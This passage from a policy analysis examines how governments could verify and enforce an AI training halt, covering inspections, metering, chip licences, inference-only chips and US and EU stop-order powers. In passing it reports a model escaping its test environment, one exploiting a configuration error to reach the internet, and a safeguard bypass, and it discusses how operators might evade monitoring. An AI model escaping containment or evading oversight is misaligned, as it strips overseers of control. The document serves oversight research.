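Military and intelligence sites are harder to inspect. The MIRI draft allows sensitive facilities to limit foreigners' physical access and rely more on automated checks. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving the factory, but they could not go inside. Checks at the gate work for missiles, which have to leave the factory to be used. A model is trained entirely within the building and can then be sent out over a cable, so Scher and colleagues conclude that power, heat and network readings at the perimeter would offer clues but not reasonable assurance. Secrecy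 is still a legitimate concern. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI limits could be reduced to levels nuclear inspectors have managed before, if governments first develop affordable methods that protect secrets.

A host government can always break its promise to admit inspectors. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the inspectors had to leave (heise online). The IAEA (2025) said that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. By that November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities, but the agency's director general said more was needed to restore full inspections (IAEA, 2025). A halt treaty leaves less time to resolve such a dispute, so it should state in advance what happens when a country shuts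 inspectors out, for example that the other parties may treat that country's uninspected sites as if they were training AI.

### Challenge inspections

Under the MIRI draft, any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspect site. If the Executive Council agrees by consensus, the host must grant access within 24 hours. During that time, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspection team is chosen from lists drawn up beforehand, and both the inspected country and the requesting country must approve it. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

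The 24-hour deadline is a risk because an operator can stop a training run in minutes and delete its files. Moving the hardware takes longer but could still be done in time. If a crew needed 15 minutes to remove each server, 20 crews could remove 1,250 servers, holding 10,000 chips, in about 16 hours. Watching the exits therefore matters as much as the visit.

The larger weakness is the consensus rule, which lets the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council vote against it within 12 hours. A halt treaty could copy that rule, but with a council that starts with only two members, a single request would have to be enough. A country that could not veto inspections might also refuse to sign.

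Even under the OPCW's favourable rule, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the rule took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW, which has instead sent special missions to places such as Syria. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states do not request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose letting unusual computing patterns trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

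The IAEA has avoided some of the same difficulty by making short-notice entry routine, so that a visit does not imply an accusation. Its inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, and did so 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. A halt treaty could combine random visits to registered sites with automatic visits to suspect sites.

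If alarms triggered inspections automatically, the limit on visits would need to be higher than the 20 a year in the MIRI draft. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings large enough to hold a cluster of about 100 H100-equivalents. An alarm that wrongly flagged 5% of them each year would trigger 50 visits. Spread evenly, those visits would use up the limit by late May, leaving none for a credible tip from a whistleblower.

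## Equipment that stops chips or shows that only permitted work continues

Once inspectors are inside a data centre, the quickest way to stop training is to cut the power. Governments can do this with today's technology, but it also stops inference for every service that runs on those chips. To stop only training, they need equipment that makes training impractical or shows that the chips are doing something else. Technicians would have to install most of it before the halt is triggered.

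80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode for a general audience, points out that governments could stop companies building stronger models while people kept using ChatGPT. A halt only has to forbid building stronger models, but rival governments would also want proof that data centres still running existing models are doing nothing else. For the United States alone, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests first ordering companies to use all their compute for inference until regulators have measures that let training resume. Auditors and fines could help enforce such an order domestically.

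If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can also suspend its account without affecting other customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as deployable now. Suspension does not work on companies that own their data centres, and it depends on software. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) treats an advanced model as a possible insider threat and argues for controls that the model cannot reach. If a halt is triggered because a model has escaped its developer's control, officials have good reason to prefer switches and cables to commands sent over a network the model might reach.

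### Switching a site off under watch

The operator would follow its rehearsed shutdown plan. Large sites would shut down in stages, because a sudden drop of several hundred megawatts can disturb the grid. Inspectors would watch the power meter reading fall, seal the switches that feed the server halls, and leave cameras behind.

An ordinary power meter is accurate enough to show that the site stays off. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 MW when running. If inspectors allowed it 1 MW for lighting, security and pumps, an owner who diverted all of that to chips could run about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would need more than six years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

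*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both facility power metering and inspection as deployable now. Before a halt is triggered, a government needs seals, cameras, and meters that foreign inspectors trust, including meters on generators at sites that produce their own power. None of this requires research, and technicians could probably install the equipment at a site within days.

Switching off every large site would stop nearly all use of language models, along with the scientific computing that shares the buildings. In late 2025 Google alone processed about 480 trillion tokens a month, according to Clymer in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. Tokens are the word fragments that these models read and write. Governments would therefore want to keep some sites running, and each site they equip in advance is one fewer they would have to shut down.

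### Disconnecting or slowing the links between chips

Training and inference use the connections between chips very differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data and exchange their results every few seconds. In inference, a rack of servers mostly receives text and sends text back. Clymer looks at whether governments could use this difference to quickly slow training without slowing inference.

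The simplest method is to unplug the fast cables between racks. Clymer puts their speed at about 400 gigabytes per second and suggests replacing them with ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes per second. Simple devices on these connections could then limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes per second.

That limit is close to what text services need. Google handled 480 trillion tokens a month, or about 185 million a second. Clymer estimates that Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 30,000 racks of 100, so each rack handled about 6,000 tokens a second. At three or four bytes per token, that is roughly 20 kilobytes per second. Services that produce video would need far more bandwidth, so a government would have to stop or exempt them.

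The effect on ordinary training is large. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each rack sends out one update for all of them, at one byte per parameter.

| Connection | Speed per rack | Time to send one full update |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cables | 400 gigabytes per second | 2.5 seconds |
| Ordinary cables | 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours |
| Ordinary cables with limiters | 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |

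The table overstates the slowdown, because developers can shrink these updates and send them less often, as they already do in distributed training. Clymer thinks limits on communication alone might hardly slow training, especially newer kinds in which a model mostly generates attempts at a task and learns from the results. He would combine the limits with the checks described below.

Clymer thinks governments could securely install both measures with a year's notice. Removing the cables would take less time. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 1,000 racks. If a two-person crew took 30 minutes per rack, 20 crews would finish in 25 hours. Preparation would take longer, because operators would need to stock slower cables and test beforehand that their inference software still works when racks cannot exchange data quickly. An operator that had never run its models this way might be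 offline for weeks while engineers rewrote the software.

Chip designers could also build chips that communicate quickly only with a fixed group of approved chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on a version that would have kept communication outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls such chip-level restrictions speculative and finds no published analysis of what speed limit would block frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

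### Metering power and network traffic

Meters would let a site keep running while inspectors look for signs of training. Operators already record much of the data needed, such as power draw, chip-hours and network use, for billing. In tests, software that reads these signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically measured the software's accuracy when an operator is trying to disguise the work.

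Even in a cooperative setting, 95% accuracy is too low for an automatic penalty. If 100 sites were lawfully running inference and the software misjudged 5% of them, it would raise five false alarms each time it checked. Power readings are weaker evidence, because climate models and other scientific work also keep chips busy for weeks. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Inspectors can use these signals to choose which site to question, but they need other evidence before they punish anyone.

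In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for ways that governments could, within about a year, start checking where chips are, who uses them and whether anyone uses them for prohibited purposes. Officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald designed them for export controls but say they could also help monitor international agreements. A government could therefore set up much of this layer of enforcement for export controls, years before any halt.

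Network taps copy everything that passes through a cable, which shows verifiers how much data moves and when. The copies would need little storage at a site that already limits its traffic. A thousand racks limited to 100 kilobytes per second each produce at most 8.6 terabytes a day, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. To learn whether the data is the output of an approved model, verifiers have to reproduce some of it.

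### Re-running a sample of the declared work

In this check, the developer declares the program its servers are running, including the model. Taps record the requests that enter each server and the answers that leave it. Verifiers choose some requests at random, run them through the declared model on separate machines, and compare the results with the recorded answers. If they match, the servers probably used the declared model.

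A small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If verifiers re-run one answer in 10,000, a site that produced 50,000 answers in an undeclared way has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. These checks would use about 0.01% of the site's computing power if the verifiers' machines were as efficient as the operator's.

Exact matching is the hard part because tiny differences in timing and rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same question. According to Clymer, current prototypes leave about 1% of output traffic unexplained, and he wants to get that below 0.01%. Verifiers would also need a copy of the model, which its owner may refuse to give to a rival state. Researchers are trying to split models so that verifiers can re-run one part without learning anything useful about the whole.

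Re-running shows that the answers are genuine, but the chips could still be doing other work between answers. Clymer describes two additions that address this. One is for verifiers to measure how much computing power or memory the declared requests needed and compare it with what the servers have. The other is to wipe each rack's memory regularly so that nothing undeclared can build up. To confirm a wipe, verifiers have the chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from a known starting number, then ask for random pieces of it. A chip can answer quickly only if it stores the data. The operator then reloads the approved model.

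| Measure | Secure within a year, in Clymer's view | Level that would convince him |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast cables | yes | not enough alone |
| Traffic limiters | yes, to 100 kilobytes per second | not enough alone |
| Re-running answers | probably, though perhaps not to below 1% unexplained | less than 0.01% of traffic unexplained |
| Accounting for capacity | probably, but nobody has shown a robust version | more than 95% of computation explained |
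| Memory wipes | perhaps impractical | a wipe every few minutes |

Clymer thinks that reaching any of the last three levels would probably slow training substantially with today's methods. The 95% figure comes from his assumption that a state might hide about 5% of its chips. Past that point, more precision at the declared sites helps little, because the hidden chips become the larger problem.

When he first wrote, he knew of no prototype that met any of these levels. He later added that accounting for memory and re-running answers were probably workable, and that someone would probably build prototypes of some measures within months. Memory wipes look furthest from his target. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each holds 19.2 terabytes of memory, and a wipe has to cover more than 99.99% of it. An early trial at Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe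 one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Keeping storage drives outside the monitored racks would shorten the wipe, though probably not to a few minutes.

Amodo is also building the most complete published pilot of re-running. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s, a successor to the H100, combined with a method for comparing answers that do not match exactly. The firm has separate projects on tap design and reading power use. Lucid Computing, a startup, works on open standards and trials in real data centres. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in Time, covers what Perrigo called a small group of engineers.

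The field is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed re-running computations, secure computing and physical sensors. But a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about a thousand times as many racks as Amodo's pilot.

Clymer estimates that governments would need about a year to put his stricter measures in place, and that developers would then need at least another year to find ways around them. He makes no such estimate for a period when AI systems are speeding up AI research. This omission matters for a conditional halt because a dangerous advance in AI ability is the kind of trigger governments have in mind. If they activated the halt before installing any equipment, they would have a year of blackouts or unverified inference during the most uncertain period.

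### Chips that need a renewable licence

A digital licence would move the off switch into the chip. An authority signs a short electronic message that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature with a key fixed into its circuits at the factory, and it subtracts from the allowance as it computes. When the allowance runs out and no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one scheme in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. Parts of the idea are already in commercial use, since Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

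To start a halt, the authority would stop signing licences, but chips would continue running until their current licences expired. After the halt was triggered, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at half utilisation could perform up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP with 30-day licences, or up to 4.3 × 10^24 with one-day licences. Short licences make the halt faster, but a day's failure at the licensing office could then shut down data centres everywhere.

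The most detailed design comes from James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, and space on the chip is not an obstacle. But the design might complicate the layout, and outsiders would trust it only after examining how the maker designed and built the chip and loaded its keys.

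A simple licence stops inference as well as training. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* makes the same objection to any switch that stops a whole chip, and argues for chips that run at full speed until someone needs to slow them. Petrie's paper suggests that later versions could license only particular models or approved kinds of work. That would suit a halt much better than a plain off switch, because inference on approved models could continue.

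Licences come too late for a halt in the next few years. Nobody has demonstrated a working prototype of on-chip metering, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, plus another 4 years before enough chips carry them. If the firms began in January 2027, they would reach that stage between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Clymer thinks governments might have robust security features on chips after only about two years of work. Both estimates could be right if his is for the first chips and the longer one is for most chips.

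Delay also leaves more chips without the mechanism. If the world's stock doubles every year, the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would become 57 million in 18 months. If every new chip carried a licence from then on, 94% of all chips would have one four years later, but the 57 million older chips would still exist unless their owners had scrapped them.

Governments would also have to agree on who signs the licences. If every government in a group must approve each licence, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a majority is enough, a coalition can shut down the chips of a country it dislikes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote disabling as politically speculative for this reason, and finds that proposals to share control over it lack detailed designs.

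### Modules that show tampering

Meters and licences are useful only if the owner cannot secretly alter them. One group of designs puts a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data pass through this processor, which can count the chip's work and produce signed records of it. If someone opens the enclosure, it erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip by burning out tiny fuses. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security could take several years. Nobody yet knows how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

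Some building blocks, such as confidential computing, are already on sale. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and its newer Blackwell chips can use confidential computing to support verification for less sensitive work at limited scale. Highly sensitive work would need serious investment in data centre security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet work across many chips at once, as a frontier training run would require.

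Sites can use a cheaper approach while they wait for sealed chips. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes linking the signed reports that chips and servers already produce with tamper-evident cameras and building entry logs. An auditor would then have records of both the programs that ran and the people near the machines. The system could be installed in existing buildings, but each maker's equipment reports differently, so someone would have to integrate the reports.

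The security need not be perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the standard used in nuclear inspection, where equipment reliably shows when someone has tampered with it. A state that broke a seal would then have to explain itself. Engineers have a much better chance of meeting this standard than of building hardware that a determined government can never defeat. TamperSec, a company in this area, took part in an early meeting on verification for AI treaties that the Future of Life Institute initiated. The post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the meeting and calls verification an orphaned problem that many influential people had noticed and left unaddressed.

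### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed that governments stop the production of chips that can train new models and let factories make inference-only chips instead. Owners would phase out the old chips once enough new ones were available. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained this "hardwired pause" in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. They envision a pause of about ten years between the United States and China, in which each country wants to stop if it can be sure that the other has.

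An inference-only chip leaves out or restricts operations that training needs. It could also block any model that has not passed safety tests. The strictest version has one finished model built permanently into its circuits. Taalas, a Canadian company, has made such a chip for a small model from Meta. The newsletter article *Hardwired* gives the company's own figures, about 17,000 tokens per second for each user and about 200 watts of power, and notes the lack of independent tests.

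AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, has agreed to buy Taalas. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many businesses will want chips that they must replace to change models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* counters that such chips would become more attractive under a pause, since models would change less often. That is probably true once a pause begins, but until then customers have good reason to keep buying flexible chips. A government that wanted a large stock of inference-only chips ready beforehand would therefore have to pay for them or require them.

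The first delay is manufacturing, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inference-only chips are one to four years away. Several chips sold for inference today could do training without much extra effort, so designers would have to deliberately make the new ones bad at training.

Replacing the old chips takes longer. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted. If owners replaced 95% of those 20.2 million, about a million old chips would remain, enough for ten training runs of that size at once. The hardware alone would guarantee the pause only once nearly all the old chips were gone.

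The proposal therefore cannot provide an immediate stop, and is not presented as one. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would need a separate plan for existing chips in the meantime, and that verification tools were still in development. For its first years, a hardwired pause would depend on the same power cuts, cable limits and checks as any other halt.

Its advantage is that the number of chips able to train stops growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing while everyone obeys a pause, a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner. Suppose a state hides 1% of its chips and its total stock doubles every year. After a five-year pause, its hidden capacity would be 32 times what it was at the start. If no one could make more training-capable chips, the hidden stock would stay the same size, although better training methods would still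 let the state do more with it.

Chip production is also easier to control than existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and governments could suspend any known factory that refused tracking. Officials could prepare the suspension orders in advance and issue them the day the halt is activated. An article in Mint lists several conditions, including a sufficiently complete count of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. It also warns that the companies owning today's best models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. Its proposal would let a few internationally governed research sites keep training-capable chips for declared, open work.

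### Whether inference-only checks should come first

Engineers with limited time and money disagree about whether to build checks for inference before checks for training. The AI Futures Project's long-term scenario, Plan A in its AI 2040 publication, relies heavily on inference checks. As *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Training during the pause takes place only in audited clusters. Outside those clusters, the plan would remove the fast links between racks, limit and record the racks' traffic, wipe memory and re-run samples of work.

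The main argument for introducing inference checks before training checks is that inference is easier to recognise. Verifiers only have to confirm that a known model produced certain answers, whereas to verify training they must decide which training is acceptable and follow a run for months. One commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends starting with inference and, until training checks are ready, auditing models after they are trained. Inference checks are also the only ones that let data centres reopen in the first weeks of a conditional halt.

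Clymer questions whether the checks work at all at today's precision. Many newer training methods consist largely of running the model, so training and inference resemble each other more than they used to. If the checks fall short of the precision levels he sets, a government might install expensive equipment and wrongly announce that training had stopped. His levels are specific enough for engineers to test, and governments could run those tests before relying on the equipment.

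Hidden chips limit what any check at a declared site can achieve. Clymer thinks it would be hard to know whether China had diverted 5% of its compute to secret data centres, while the AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's compute would be unmonitored. If a country had 1.12 million advanced chips, the number Epoch AI attributes to China without naming owners, 5% would be 56,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 41 days at half utilisation. With 0.1%, the same run would take more than five years. But hidden chips limit training checks just as much, and they are mainly a reason to spend more on finding chips.

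It is harder to stop permitted inference from advancing AI, because a capable model can write code and design experiments for its successor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning users' prompts and models' answers for signs of forbidden research. Inference needs relatively few chips, so the scanning would be reliable only if it covered nearly all of the relevant clusters. A state or its contractors would also be monitoring what people type into AI systems, which is far more intrusive than the chip counts and power readings that other parts of a halt require.

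A halt limited to large training runs does not need that scanning. Research could continue, adding to the overhang that worries Lifland. For an emergency stop of a few months, that is a reasonable trade-off for keeping services open. In a pause of five or ten years, the accumulated research would matter more, and verifiers would need to check training as well. Plan A and the hardwired pause both allow research sites, which would be training models throughout.

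## The legal power to order a stop, and the penalties behind it

Seals, cable limits and meters can stop training on the day a halt is activated only if someone has the legal authority to order their use. As of December 2026, no official in the United States or the European Union clearly has the authority to order a developer to stop a training run. Several officials can restrict the release of a finished model, and in June one did so within hours.

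### What a stop order needs

A stop order can work within hours only if a legislature has decided beforehand who may issue it, whom it binds, what finding it requires, when it takes effect and when a court may review it.

The power to order a stop should belong to one named official with a deputy, because a committee takes days to meet. The order should bind the developer, the operator of the site and any cloud provider, since each of them can stop the run. The declaration that the treaty's trigger has been met should be enough legal basis for the order. If the official had to show that each run was dangerous, a developer whose own model had shown no signs of danger could keep training.

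The order has to take effect on delivery, because ten days of legal argument would allow the example cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents to perform another 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company still needs a hearing soon afterwards. A mistaken order could set its work back by months, and an official who never has to justify an order may issue one against a company the government dislikes.

The statute should also list what the company must do besides stopping, such as preserving its logs and admitting inspectors. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, describe how the FBI demanded Apple's help in 2016 to get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, the FBI paid someone else to break in, and no court decided whether the government could compel the company to help. A government that relied on implied powers to enforce a halt could face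 the same unanswered question.

### The export-control letter of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours it had switched both off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), because it could not check its users' nationality in real time (Maldonado, 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*). Its other models stayed available. Commerce acted after learning of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

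Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

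The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Commerce had also advised industry three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

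An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, raises the same doubt, because a user who types a question never sees the model's internal numbers. It treats the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as an even weaker basis, partly because that law protects the exchange of "informational materials".

One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Commerce exempted some trusted partners three days later and withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

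The letter was as fast as a halt requires, but it restricted access to finished models rather than training. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. The letter could have hindered training indirectly, because it initially covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the chips could have kept running without them. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process.

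Other American powers have the same limit. The government has used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers, but not to stop their training runs. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's voluntary review of new models has become a licensing system without authority from Congress. Even if that is right, the system governs the release of models, not their training.

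### The European Commission's powers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its model, and tell the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

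These powers cover the release of a model much more clearly than its training. The Commission might argue that a developer can reduce the risk from a model already on sale only by stopping work on its successor. But the act does not list a training halt among the measures, and the developer could answer that the successor is still in research, which the act exempts. The Commission must also hear a company before fining it. Its main leverage is access to the European market, which a developer does not need until training is over.

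### The bills before Congress

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest to a stop-order statute. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Development includes training, but a developer whose run had not yet passed 10^26 FLOP could dispute that its model qualified.

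An order would bind the developer as soon as the Secretary served it. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helped to breach it, which could include a cloud provider. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could do so without warning if the danger left no time to give it. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, unless the company raised a constitutional claim. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the final order.

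The government's deadlines are tight. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary doesn't issue one in time, the suspension ends, and the Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

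The bill as written would still not support a conditional halt. Each order must name a developer and a model, and the Secretary must find that this model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If the danger sign appeared in one company's model, the Secretary would have no ground for stopping its rivals. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have to report a loss of control that harmed nobody, but the government could act only on large events.

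The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June letter on that ground. But another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to this section. If Congress later passed a law to implement a halt treaty and left out the reference, developers could challenge stop orders issued under that law as unenforceable.

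*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another forum post, criticises a more practical weakness. Someone has to prepare the finding, serve the order and answer the phone at night, so without staff the power would be slow to use.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same month, concerns models already in use. Large companies that offer powerful AI systems to others would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would check that it had complied, with an on-site inspection if necessary.

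The bill does not let the Secretary stop a training run, and it does not cover models that their developers use only internally. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for the law (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Yet that attack began when an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment, so OpenAI could have argued that the testing exclusion applied. Lieu's office also says that the current text does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

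The most direct proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike a conditional halt, which begins when a condition is met, this pause would come first and end when its condition was met.

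All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for frontier model safety laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

### Agreements on the foreign-investment model

A government can also bind a company by contract. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, negotiates agreements that compel companies to do or avoid certain things. A former CFIUS negotiator writes in Homeland Security Newswire that the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

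A developer could sign an agreement of this kind years before a halt. The developer would promise to stop covered training within, say, six hours of activation, to admit inspectors and to accept set penalties. Officials could negotiate different terms with each company, which would be hard to write into a statute.

Getting companies to sign is difficult. They accept terms from CFIUS because they want approval for a deal, and CFIUS has authority only over transactions that involve foreign investment. A developer with American investors and American chips has no such reason to negotiate, so the government would have to withhold something else, such as a facility licence or permission to export. Commerce had that kind of leverage over Anthropic in June, when it could have asked for a standing commitment in return for lifting the letter.

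| Power | Status in December 2026 | Reaches a training run? | Takes effect at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | doubtful, aimed at models on the market | no |
| "Is informed" export letter | in force, legal basis disputed | only by keeping foreign staff away | yes |
| CFIUS agreement | in force, foreign investment only | if the company agrees to it | if the terms say so |
| FRONTIER Act | bill | yes, one named model at a time | yes |
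| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | no | yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | bill | yes, all advanced development | on becoming law |

### How fast willing developers have stopped

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training, which gives a rough idea of how a halt might go in the best case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each company chose which training to stop, and neither stopped all of it.

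The September pause was broader. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, but not its less capable ones, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. The Press Trust of India gave the same date for the incident, so OpenAI seems to have stopped within about a day.

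Outsiders could confirm very little of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A foreign government relying on such announcements would have believed for three weeks that the chips were idle. In that time the example cluster could perform about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

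These cases support the assumption that operators can stop their runs within two days of an order. They are weak evidence of how an unwilling developer would respond, because each company chose when and what to stop and knew it could restart whenever it liked.

### What a breach costs

A company that cares only about money will breach a halt if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the probability of being punished. For a firm with a yearly turnover of $40 billion, which is equal to or somewhat below that of the largest AI developers, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days of turnover.

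Suppose the firm secretly trains a better model while its rivals obey, and the model raises its turnover by 10% for one quarter, a gain of $1 billion. A fine of $1.2 billion deters the firm only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 83%. Delay weakens the fine further. If the firm expects to pay in three years and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the fine is worth $0.9 billion today, and the breach is profitable even if punishment is certain.

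The $1 billion is an assumption, and turnover is not profit. But the real gain could easily be larger, because the halt makes cheating more valuable by keeping rivals idle, and a lead over them might last for years.

The table compares sanctions for the same firm, assuming that it trains in breach for 69 days and, for the daily fines, that it commits one violation a day. The example cluster needs 69 days for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

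| Sanction | Maximum for this firm | When it takes hold | Available against a banned run today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act fine | $1.2 billion | after an investigation and a hearing | only if the firm also breaks a duty under the act |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | after a lawsuit | no, covers transparency and reporting |
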